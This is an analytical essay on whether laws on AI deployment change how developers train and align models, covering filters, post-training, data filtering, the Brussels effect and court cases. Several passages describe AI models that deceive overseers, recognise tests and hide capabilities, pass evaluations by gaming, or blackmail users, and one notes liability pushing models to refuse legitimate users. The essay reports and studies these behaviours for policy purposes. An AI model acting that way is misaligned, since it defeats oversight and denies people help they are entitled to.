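# Can rules on deployment shape how developers train and align their models?

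## How a rule on deployment could reach a training run

AI companies train a model before they sell it, and most of the law on AI applies to its sale and use. A regulator may set conditions for putting a model on the market, a government department may write conditions into a contract, and a court may award damages to someone whom a chatbot has harmed. By then the developer has settled much of how the model behaves, during months of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and safeguard most advanced models. A product on sale is easier to regulate because it has a seller and users who can complain.

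A deployment rule is a legal or contractual condition that takes effect when someone sells, buys, releases or uses a model, whether or not it mentions training. Training-time alignment means choosing data, objectives and feedback to try to make a model behave as its developers intend. Deployment rules may not change training-time alignment, because a company can often comply without changing the model.

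### From raw text to a released product

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine the strength of the connections in a large network. Developers first collect text and other data from across the internet, remove duplicates and some harmful material, and put the rest into a standard form. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model processes this data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little each time the model makes a mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has picked up an enormous amount of information, including how much paracetamol a child can take, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

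In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't (reinforcement learning). They alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. Most work on safe behaviour happens at this stage, according to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which proposes moving some of it into pretraining.

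The developer then builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and software that screens content. Finally, the developer releases the product to customers, though the company may already be using the model for its own work (internal deployment).

A model's weights don't change while people use it. ChatGPT recalls a user's name by looking up stored text, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), and its weights change only when the company trains and ships a new version. An inspector who tests a model today can therefore expect the result to hold until the next version. For the same reason, a rule on deployment can change the weights only through later training.

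### Weights, system prompts and filters

The weights hold what the model has learnt, including information and habits such as declining to help build a bomb. The system prompt is a set of instructions in ordinary language that the company places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A filter is software outside the weights that blocks or changes what goes into the model or comes out of it. A company can change a system prompt or filter without training anything.

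Deployment and training overlap a little, because a system prompt works only as well as post-training has taught the model to obey it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a ranking of instructions in which a few hard rules apply to everyone, while users can switch off many defaults. For example, a user who asks for a mocking "roast" should generally get one, despite a default against abuse, but no user should get help building a bomb.

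A filter and a trained refusal can look the same from outside. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) records 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts by eight models from Chinese providers to answer purely financial questions. One trigger was a line about Hong Kong protests in Ralph Lauren's annual filing, and one model's refusal came as an error code from the provider's filter. Reaching a model through an intermediary's servers could hide such a filter entirely, so the paper attributes each refusal to the combination of model and access route.

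Where a restriction is placed matters to anyone who wants a rule to have wide effects. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that a restriction in the serving software binds only the provider's own service, while one in the weights goes with every copy. Suppose a model maker (the company that trains a general-purpose model) sells access to an application builder, which adapts the model for a pharmacy's website. The website always runs the model's weights but may never run the model maker's chat-window filter.

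### Four kinds of deployment rule

Regulators or licensing bodies apply market-access rules before or at release, and can keep a product off the market. Buyers, often governments, set procurement rules, which matter when they sign or renew a contract. Courts impose liability after harm has occurred and somebody sues. Incident-reporting rules require a company to tell an authority soon after something goes wrong, and the company faces pressure from how the authority or the public uses that information.

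Developers already face liability claims over medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a California suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models combines several kinds of rule. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety non-profit, developers of the riskiest models file a safety report before release and report incidents affecting critical infrastructure within two days. The measures it lists for controlling risk include filtering, refusal training and staged access, so developers have a good deal of choice about where to act.

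### One rule, five levels of response

A hypothetical market-access rule might forbid chatbots from giving dosage advice to minors. A developer could respond at any of five levels, from leaving the model unchanged to rebuilding it.

A developer can respond to a rule on deployment by withholding the product. It might close the service to under-18s in the country that passed the rule, or stay out of that country entirely. If it closes the service to under-18s, teenagers there cannot sign up, and adults may have to prove their age. The model does not change, and teenagers elsewhere continue to use it.

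A company can respond to a rule on deployment by changing only its documentation. It adds a line to its terms of use, records in the model's documentation that the product is not for telling children what dose of a medicine to take, and files that documentation with the regulator. Users might notice the new small print, but a fourteen-year-old who asks how much ibuprofen to take gets the same answer as before.

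A developer can comply by filtering, which requires one program to estimate who is a minor and another to recognise dosage advice. OpenAI already has the first kind. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a separate model that estimates age from signals such as how old the account is and when the user is active. Adults it misjudges can restore full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking service. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company has since August 2026 automatically placed users who seem or say they are under 18 in a teen version. For the dosage rule, a second program would scan each answer on these accounts and replace any dose with a stock message. The developer could also add an instruction to the system prompt, such as "do not give doses to this user", which changes the model's input but leaves its weights alone. Teenagers would see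 the stock message or a short refusal, and so would adults misclassified as teenagers until they verified their age. Developers may well accept some overreach. Chen's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (2026) reports that the new limits apply even to questions that appear harmless.

The developer can change post-training. It writes the rule into its specification and builds practice conversations in which the user mentions being fifteen, or asks about the dose between two homework questions. It rewards answers that withhold the dose and suggest talking to a pharmacist or a parent. It also needs plenty of conversations with nurses and parents, or the model will learn to refuse everyone. OpenAI publishes such a specification, the Model Spec, which it last revised in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. After this training,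 the user gets a refusal in the model's own words, fitted to the conversation, even on the pharmacy's website. But the information is still in the weights. A boy who claims to be thirty will probably be told the dose, and *Beyond Safe Data* cites work suggesting that alignment confined to post-training may remain shallow, changing the model's behaviour but not much of its underlying capabilities.

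A developer can also change the pretraining data so that the model never learns doses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did something close to this with medicine as a whole. They used a classifier to pick out medical words and passages for removal, then trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, did slightly worse in biology and showed no noticeable loss elsewhere. The largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

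After Rathi and Radford cut medical words from the training data, some of the resulting models answered health questions with confident nonsense ("Bone cysts are a type of bacteria"), so a developer would want to add refusal training. With that training, the filtered models refused health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of a 6.9-billion-weight model, and the filtering used under one per cent of the training computation. The model withstood 10,000 steps of retraining meant to restore the knowledge, but it could still use such information when somebody supplied it in the conversation. A model trained without medical text could presumably still help a teenager read a medicine leaflet pasted into the conversation.

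Pretraining is a poor place to implement this particular rule. The rule depends on who is asking, but removing knowledge from the training data withholds it from a nurse as well as a child. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that data filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies, such as toxicity or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, and treating minors differently from adults is a tendency. Changing the model earlier in training therefore doesn't automatically improve compliance, and a developer that changes only post-training, or even just adds a good filter to the deployed model, may be responding sensibly.

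### What has to hold for the rule to change training

A rule on deployment can affect training only if the developer already expects enforcement when it chooses data and sets up training, months before the model the rule will apply to exists. If it thinks the regulator will never check, or will accept a line in the terms of use, the rule gives it no reason to train the model differently.

For the rule to affect training, the cheapest adequate fix must also be a change in training. A company that runs its own chat service can usually add a filter for less than it would spend on retraining, so the rule will usually affect its training only if a filter is inadequate. Filters are inadequate when the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can make the people who download them run a filter. They may also be inadequate when application builders bypass them, or when they block so many adults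 that customers leave.

The test also has to detect whether a refusal comes from a filter or from the model's weights. An inspector who types questions into the ordinary app will see a refusal in both cases. Even testing the model without its filters can mislead. A developer may train to the test, improving the score on the inspector's questions without improving what the questions are meant to measure. Models may also recognise that they are probably being tested (evaluation awareness). The *International AI Safety Report* found in February 2026 that this had become more common.

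Finally, the change must carry over to later models, which nothing guarantees. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that safety training sits in the same weights as everything else, with nothing to protect it from later updates, and that a new base model starts without it. The dosage rule carries over to the next version only if the developer keeps using the practice conversations and the scoring. Training a model on another model's outputs can help. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which political refusals by the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 passed to smaller models trained on its outputs.

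A rule on deployment has a lasting effect on training only if all four conditions hold at once. If each had a three in four chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about a third of the time. The conditions aren't independent, since a regulator with a serious test also gives developers reason to expect enforcement, but we still shouldn't assume that a strict rule will work.

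### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence that a restriction is in a model's weights is that it persists when someone runs the model without the company's filters and system prompt. Researchers can test this on any model with public weights, but they need the developer's cooperation for the rest. Without that access, they can look for hints in the form of a refusal. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) sorts refusals into errors, canned messages and text that the model generates itself, and treats the first two as signs of guardrails outside the model. Generated refusals are harder to interpret, because a system prompt can produce them and some only state that the model does not recognise a name. Even when a restriction is in the weights, that does not show why the developer put it there.

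Before-and-after comparisons give better evidence of whether the rule caused a change in behavior. A researcher could ask the last model trained before the rule and the first trained after it the same dosage questions, posing as the same imaginary fifteen-year-old. But successive models also differ in many other ways.

Developers can explain their motives in their own accounts, but they choose what to publish and can be wrong about the results. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that when Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested the teen version, guardrails did not work as promised.

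The remaining method is to compare firms that a rule covers with firms that it doesn't. *R1dacted* (2025) uses a version of this, counting a refusal as "local" only if a reference set of other models answers the question. Liu and colleagues warn that developers in different countries also differ in their training data, model design and alignment choices, so a gap between countries cannot show that regulation was the cause. The comparison can also understate a rule's effect. If firms make one product for all markets, a large market's rules spread abroad (the "Brussels effect"), and the firms outside the rule change too.

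The biggest difficulty for all of these methods is that companies also have commercial and reputational reasons to make the changes the law calls for. Even without a law, a company would want to avoid news coverage of its chatbot telling a thirteen-year-old how many pills to take. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for under-18s, covering dangerous substances among other things. It credited developmental science and advice from the American Psychological Association, and named no law. The change in the model would look the same whether legal pressure played no part, or played a large part and the company preferred the other explanation.

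The most informative cases are those where the law requires something that commercial incentives don't, such as a rule that irritates customers or one with an unusual cutoff. If a country set the age limit for dosage advice at sixteen, and models began to treat fifteen-year-olds differently from sixteen-year-olds only in that country, reputation would be a poor explanation. Liu and colleagues similarly hold a political request fixed and change only the country it concerns, but they note that this design cannot identify which step in a model's development produced the difference.

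## The case that deployment rules change training

Developers expect to recover the cost of training from customers, so they choose data and rewards with those customers in mind. For example, they train models to write code because businesses will pay for models that do it well. On this view, a regulator can use the same incentive to change training, even through a law that never mentions it. If a chatbot that gives children dosage advice cannot be sold in Europe, a sensible company will plan to make its model withhold that advice before training starts. The prospect of losing a lawsuit or a government contract should have much the same effect.

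### One model for many markets

In the best-known version of the argument, the legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the European Union exports its standards without needing international institutions or other countries' cooperation. Bradford explained in *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021) that few global companies can afford to give up European customers, so they change their products and behaviour to meet EU standards. Many then follow the same standards everywhere, because following several sets costs more.

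Bradford sets five conditions for this. The jurisdiction needs a large market, capable regulators and the political will to set strict rules. The rules have to target something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, rather than capital, which can. And companies must find it impossible or unprofitable to make different products for different places, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. The reason can be technical or a matter of economies of scale. Some companies could split their products but want a single global brand, or don't want to tell customers elsewhere that their interests matter less than Europeans'.

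Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this to the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft. They asked how early in development a compliant version has to "fork" from the ordinary one. If a rule requires chatbots to identify themselves, a company can add a line of text and show it only to Europeans. Similarly, Tesla used a software update to restrict Autopilot only in Europe. But a rule that affects data collection or pretraining forces a company either to train two models or to sell the compliant one everywhere. So the earlier in development a rule requires changes, the more reason companies have to apply it worldwide.

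Siegmann and Anderljung were fairly cautious about how often this would happen. They thought it likely for medical devices, and for some general-purpose models if compliance turned out to require changes in pretraining. Alex Engler forecast a limited Brussels effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*.

### Fixing the model once

Many people use a large model through another company's product. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of a firm that uses a general-purpose model to summarise job candidates' answers. The draft Act treated hiring as high-risk, and the firm might struggle to build a compliant tool on a non-compliant model. The firm could then pay the model maker extra for a contract that requires the model to comply.

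It can be cheaper for a model maker to train in the required behaviour than for each application builder to add its own safeguards. Suppose fifty builders would each have to spend $2 million on safeguards, or $100 million in total. If the model maker can get the same behaviour by spending $60 million on post-training, it can charge the builders for the work and leave both sides better off. Additional builders can then benefit at no extra cost.

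Deployment rules will only lead to changes in the shared model if builders can't comply cheaply on their own. Siegmann and Anderljung call that largely an empirical question, which depends on how much a builder can do by fine-tuning the model or filtering its outputs. If a $100,000 filter is good enough for each builder, nobody will pay to change the shared model.

### Judging results instead of methods

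A regulator can tell whether a chatbot gave a child dosing information even if it knows very little about reinforcement learning. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, distinguishes rules that prescribe methods from rules that set goals and check whether companies have reached them. Campos puts the EU's code for general-purpose models in the second group. The many methods it lists for reducing risk are optional, but companies must meet certain goals, such as stopping anyone short of a state, including their own staff, from stealing a model's weights.

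The draft AI Act shows what can go wrong when lawmakers prescribe methods. It required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which no large dataset is. Siegmann and Anderljung report that many commentators called this impracticable, and that the French government proposed softening it. They also worried that a strict reading of the clause on geographical setting could force companies to train on European data alone. Companies would then have to build a separate European model, and the Brussels effect would disappear. A regulator who instead tests whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike avoids both problems, and the developer can switch to a better training method without waiting for the law to change.

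One worry is that companies will focus on passing the tests rather than on making their models safe. Campos replies that each detailed measure in the code serves a broader duty to keep risk acceptable, so a company that games one measure can still be in breach of that duty. That helps, but the code largely lets companies decide for themselves what "acceptable" means. Henry Papadatos, who supports the code, contrasts this with aviation in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The US aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Frontier AI has no comparable number, which makes it hard for a regulator to tell a company that its results aren't good enough.

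A rule about results lets the developer choose the method, and the developer may add a filter rather than change training. The argument shows that regulators can improve a product without understanding training, but not that the improvement will come from training. Showing that requires a further argument about costs.

### A common floor

A company might want to spend $60 million on safer post-training for its chatbot. If that raises its prices or makes the chatbot refuse more often, customers may switch to a competitor with a similar chatbot. Both companies might prefer a market in which everyone did the work, but neither wants to go first. A rule that binds both companies solves this problem.

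Customers' ignorance makes the problem worse. Siegmann and Anderljung compare it to the "lemons" problem in economics, in which buyers can't judge quality, so sellers compete on things buyers can see, such as price, and the better sellers may give up. An official standard helps buyers judge quality. Siegmann and Anderljung add that when a few large firms dominate a market, they can all comply at once, so none falls behind the others. Google and Facebook, for example, applied the EU's code on online hate speech worldwide.

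Campos noticed that AI companies each chose which risks to test for, and that none was ahead on all of them. Campos hoped the code would "push the floor for the companies that are really not doing much". But a minimum standard protects a careful company only where its rivals must meet it too. Outside Europe, that company may still compete with models that don't comply with the European rules, and Siegmann and Anderljung expect customers there to switch more easily.

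### What a developer would choose

These arguments all depend on costs, so here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of $5 billion a year and makes $500 million of that in Europe, after running costs. Europe introduces a rule about how models behave, and the developer has four options.

The developer can change its one global model. The data, retraining and testing cost $60 million, and customers outside Europe like the new model a little less and spend $30 million less on it, so the total is $90 million. It can instead train a compliant model for Europe and keep the old one for everyone else, which costs the same $60 million plus $40 million to maintain two models, or $100 million in total. It can leave Europe and lose $500 million. Or it can ignore the rule and risk a fine. Papadatos gives the maximum fine for breaching the code as 3 per cent of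 worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Here the maximum is $150 million, so if the chance of paying it is 80 per cent, the expected cost is $120 million.

| Case (costs in $ million) | Change | Split | Leave | Ignore | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 90 | 100 | 500 | 120 | Change |
| Customers elsewhere spend $70 million less | 130 | 100 | 500 | 120 | Split |
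| A $10 million filter for Europe is enough | 90 | 10 | 500 | 120 | Split |
| Europe brings in only $50 million | 90 | 100 | 50 | 120 | Leave |
| The chance of a fine is 30 per cent | 90 | 100 | 500 | 45 | Ignore |
| The same 30 per cent chance, but of a fine and a year's ban | 90 | 100 | 500 | 195 | Change |

The $60 million appears under both "change" and "split", so it makes no difference to the choice between them. What matters is whether the lost sales elsewhere ($30 million) come to less than the cost of maintaining a second model ($40 million). Siegmann and Anderljung's own condition is a fuller version of this. A company sells the compliant product everywhere if

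lost sales elsewhere + extra running costs of compliance elsewhere < cost of duplication + fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with a separate product.

Running costs give developers a reason to change the model's weights. Retraining costs about the same whether the model has a million users or a billion, but if a rule requires human reviewers, each new customer adds to the cost. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators.

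The filter has the largest effect in the table. It cuts the cost of splitting from $100 million to $10 million, which leaves the developer no financial reason to change the model. A $150 million fine makes ignoring the rule more expensive than changing the model only if the chance of paying it is above 60 per cent. Papadatos doubts that such fines will deter AI companies that already spend far more than they earn. Losing access to a market this valuable is a much bigger threat.

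Companies have taken all the ways out. A study of 375 language models, which Euronews (2026) reported, found that 11 per cent of advanced releases came late to Europe or not at all, compared with the United States, because of data protection rules. When earlier EU digital laws arrived, some American firms made versions just for Europe, according to an opinion article, The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*

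Other developers have done little or nothing. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* describes companies publishing a paragraph or two while the duty applied but the European Commission could not yet enforce it. When enforcement began in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

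### The AI Act's reach in 2026

People use "Brussels effect" to describe both other governments copying a European law and developers changing their models for the European market. Either can happen without the other, so evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other.

CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few imitators of the EU's AI Act, but said the effect could return if a few large firms decided that building once to EU specifications was cheaper. Legal scholar Marco Almada argues in *Mid-Spring Self-Promotion* (AI, Law, and Otter Things, 2026) that the Act's influence has fallen short of what the Commission expected, partly because other countries can now choose from both stricter and looser templates. Europe has also weakened its own example. According to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*, an amendment that took effect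 in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Almada expects opponents of regulation elsewhere to say that Europe tried it and regretted it.

None of this refutes the claim about training, since Bradford's mechanism needs only one large market. The mechanism would be stronger if other jurisdictions copied the rule, because more revenue would then depend on following it.

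Much of the evidence about companies concerns what they write. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Only 13 per cent had a formal framework for governing AI, 53 per cent of those cited the AI Act, and 47 per cent of those citing it had their headquarters outside the EU. This last group is about a hundred companies, or 3 per cent of the sample. Many of them may have to comply anyway, because the Act covers foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU.

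Developers who share models mention the Act even less. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched more than five million records on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and found just over 1,500 that named it, or about 3 in 10,000. On the model and dataset pages among them, developers mostly claimed compliance or assigned responsibility to users further down the line. A developer could retrain a model because of the Act without mentioning it.

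*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, comes closer to measuring behaviour. It found no clear relationship between how well prepared a region's regulation was and how safely its developers' models acted. The result is hard to interpret, because a strong Brussels effect would shrink the differences between regions.

### What the argument assumes

The case that deployment rules change training depends on the four conditions already set out: developers expect enforcement when they plan training, changing the weights is the cheapest adequate fix, tests can distinguish trained behaviour from the effect of a filter, and the change carries over to later models. The missing training-data summaries offer an early check on enforcement, because more developers should publish them now that the Commission can impose penalties.

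The arguments about markets and competition add three more assumptions, and evidence could count against each of them.

- The regulated market is worth more to developers than the cost of complying. If large developers often withhold models or delay them for long periods, it isn't.
- A second version costs more than the sales lost by changing the only one. If developers routinely sell different versions in different regions, this is false for the rules in question.
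- The rule binds the careful company's main rivals. If rivals outside the rule win customers by ignoring it, the floor is too small.

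## The cases against: shallow compliance, lateness and the wrong values

Some critics of this reasoning expect developers to satisfy the law without changing how they train their models. Others think the worst dangers arise before anyone sells the model. A third group accepts that deployment rules can influence training, and objects to them for that reason.

### Developers will do the least that passes

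In the invented example above, a cheap filter removed the developer's financial reason to retrain. Producing documents usually costs even less, and a law that sounds strict can require mostly documents. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful unequal treatment by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), developers of high-risk systems owed people "reasonable care" and had to tell customers, the public and the state's attorney general how they assessed and reduced the risk. Companies using the systems had to adopt risk policies and carry out yearly impact assessments. Lawyers could write much of this paperwork without anyone retraining a model.

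A test gives developers a reason to do more, but what they do may not serve the rule's purpose. Suppose a regulator checks the rule on dosage advice with the same 500 questions every year. The developer trains on thousands of close copies of those questions and passes. The training has changed the model's weights, but the model may still answer a fifteen-year-old who asks about the dose in the middle of a homework question. The regulator can make it harder to pass this way by writing new questions each time.

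Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that any set of questions would be enough to detect deception. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger distinguishes what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. Testers can measure an ability by training the model on the task and checking its performance, and the model would find it hard to fail on purpose during that training. But a deceptive model can easily behave well while people are watching, so testers have to outwit a capable adversary to catch it. A developer may avoid that problem by preventing deception from arising.

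Hubinger therefore fears that a standard based only on behaviour could become entrenched. If passing came to mean that a model was safe, developers would have little reason to do the harder work of making sure their models aren't deceptive. Hubinger also proposes that assessors judge how well a developer understands what its training produced and why, but nobody yet knows how a developer could prove that understanding. Behavioural tests do catch many failures, so the argument is stronger against treating a pass as final than against testing.

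Companies may also influence what regulators ask for. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that techniques presented as protecting privacy or safety can also weaken regulation. They borrow the idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described in 2003 how file-sharing networks designed their software to get round copyright law.

Some of these techniques help companies avoid existing laws. Privacy law covers personal data, so a company can train on synthetic (computer-generated) data and argue that the law doesn't apply. Adobe advertised its image generator, Firefly, as designed not to infringe copyright. Yet Yew and Judge cite a report that up to 14 per cent of its training data may have come from Midjourney, another AI model, which was trained on real-world data. In cases like this, legal pressure may well change training without much benefiting the people the law protects.

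Other techniques can influence laws that legislators are still writing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in 2024 that the science of testing AI was too young for California to write very prescriptive laws. By 2025 the company's safety policy described such tests as "strong evidence" of a model's skill. Yew and Judge see an industry-wide pattern of companies treating tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises but too immature for binding law.

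Yew and Judge don't argue that the techniques necessarily fail to protect people, and their evidence, mostly company statements, couldn't establish that. Anthropic's two statements also conflict less than they seem to. A test can be good evidence of skill but poor evidence of alignment, as Hubinger believes. Anyone who agrees has a reason to be wary of writing today's tests into law, and that reason could be sound even if a company also finds it convenient.

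### The danger may come before release

Suppose a developer trains a model that deceives its overseers, uses it for a year to write code and train its successors, and never releases it. A rule that takes effect at release would never apply to it.

David Janků makes a broader version of this argument in *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the Centre for Future Generations. Janků thinks tests before release are necessary but not sufficient. A model may recognise the test and hide what it can do. Even if the developer finds the danger and keeps the model off the market, someone could steal it or release it by accident, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Janků wants governments to define some systems as too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development begins.

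One of Janků's examples, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening users after its release, fits this conclusion less well. It seems a better argument for reporting incidents and correcting the model than for guarantees before development, because a developer can't easily guarantee against a fault that nobody has thought of.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of its models or their uses. They expect that traits such as a tendency to deceive, if they arise, will arise during training. Users will generally be unable to detect or fix these traits, so regulating users makes little sense as a way to deal with a model that might blackmail them. The risks also extend well beyond users, because a misaligned model could help to train new models or monitor the company's security, and its faults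 could then spread.

Lawmakers could instead regulate models during training, as California tried to do with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this threshold would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power a company uses to generate training data. A law that applied only to models with dangerous traits would have a worse flaw, because developers could avoid it by not looking for those traits.

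Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count between five and ten American firms at the frontier. They base their approach on financial regulation. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, so American law often regulates the whole bank. An AI company might similarly have to report regularly on any dangerous tendencies it found in models it was training, storing or using, including those it never sells. Because the rules would apply to the company, nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

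A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already have ways of treating related firms as one, and that the trick would be obvious with so few firms involved. Another objection is that models well behind the frontier could one day help people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the leading firms would still need rules of their own in that case, but admit they have no very good answer for other developers.

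Their proposal also leaves open what a company would have to do. They mention options ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. If the law requires only reports, companies can comply by writing reports, and the problem of shallow compliance returns at an earlier stage. Deployment rules can still help against traits that form in training, since a developer that expects a serious test can prepare for it. But a rule that applies at release can do little about a model that the company uses only internally.

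### Governments may choose the wrong values

In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to stop Colorado from enforcing its discrimination law. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) called the law an attempt to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". The law's definition of discrimination exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI argued that it would have to alter Grok to follow the state's view of which unequal treatment was acceptable.

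xAI also argued that developers make value judgments at every stage of building a model. In one of its examples, a developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets trains a model to name Oklahoma's star as the best basketball player instead of Denver's. A government that controls release could demand similar adjustments on more serious subjects.

Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that Colorado's law did not expressly require ideological bias, only measures against discrimination. The US Justice Department, which joined the case on xAI's side, argued more narrowly that if a state can find discrimination from statistics alone, companies will adjust their models by race and sex until results are equal across groups. In hiring, where one applicant's gain is another's loss, that would mean discriminating against other applicants.

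The federal government soon faced the same objection. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, released its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under the proposal, a company that steers a model away from what consumers reasonably expect may be deceiving them, even if it does so to obey a state law. President Trump had ordered the FTC to issue such a statement, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

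Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign on free expression, answered that there is no neutral model to go back to, since post-training always involves choosing which answers to prefer. They accepted that the government may well be free to set such terms for models it buys, but warned that a later Commission could use the same power over the whole market to police what models tell people about climate science or vaccines. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) also denied that models start out unbiased, and defended removing unlawful bias as a feature.

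This objection is strong because it applies whoever is in power. A government that can make models refuse to explain poisons can probably also make them refuse to discuss an election. But the objection matters most for rules about opinions and disputed facts. A rule against giving children information about medicine doses would be hard to use for propaganda.

The objection may also apply to reporting duties. xAI has also challenged a California law on disclosing training data. LawAI, a research institute, warns that xAI's arguments, if accepted, would call into question many other transparency rules, including those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan's mildest version of company regulation relies on disclosure, so it could face the same objection.

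Critics also object to the cost. HB 1709, a Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI with a material effect on decisions such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. But they also say the bill exempted users that the federal government classes as small businesses, so the example better fits a medium-sized employer. More broadly, they argue that companies facing this much paperwork may not adopt AI at all.

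Deployment rules can also make models less useful. If a developer pays a penalty when its chatbot tells a child a drug dose, but nothing when it refuses to tell a nurse, the developer has a reason to train it to refuse too often. The effects may also spread well beyond the place that made the rule. xAI complained that Colorado's law might force it to retrain its model for the whole country, since the law applied to any system that affected a single Colorado resident. Such retraining would resemble the Brussels effect inside one country.

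### Shallow and intrusive at once

A critic can't complain that compliance is shallow and also that the government is rewriting a model's values in training, if both complaints are about the same rule and the same behaviour. When developers comply with filters and paperwork, the government isn't rewriting those values.

xAI's own case shows the difficulty. The company said that compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining" Grok, and Barnes & Thornburg list extra guardrails among the options it gave, alongside changes to the training data. As xAI explains, a guardrail can be a system prompt or a filter. xAI already uses Grok's system prompt to tell the model not to shy away from well-supported claims that are politically incorrect. If a prompt can carry xAI's values, one might also carry Colorado's. The FTC's proposal offers a cheaper way out still, since a company may be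 able to avoid a charge of deception by being truthful about its model's aims.

Colorado's law never took effect, so nobody found out what xAI would have done. In *xAI v. Weiser*, the court suspended enforcement in April at the request of both sides (Gibson, 2026), and Colorado replaced the law in May. Companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the new version, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

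The free-speech complaint still applies if companies use only filters, because a filter that blocks a lawful opinion censors it just as a model trained to withhold it would. The filter, however, affects only the provider's own service.

The complaints about shallow compliance and the wrong values could both be true of different behaviours, which would be the worst outcome. Governments might get their political preferences into the weights while developers met the safety rules with documents and a good test score. This could happen because an official can check in a minute what a chatbot says about a banned protest, but may never find out whether it would deceive its developer. The complaint about lateness could hold as well, because even a rule that changed every model on sale could miss one that a company kept for itself.

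### What the evidence has to decide

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and the experience of other industries bears on several of them.

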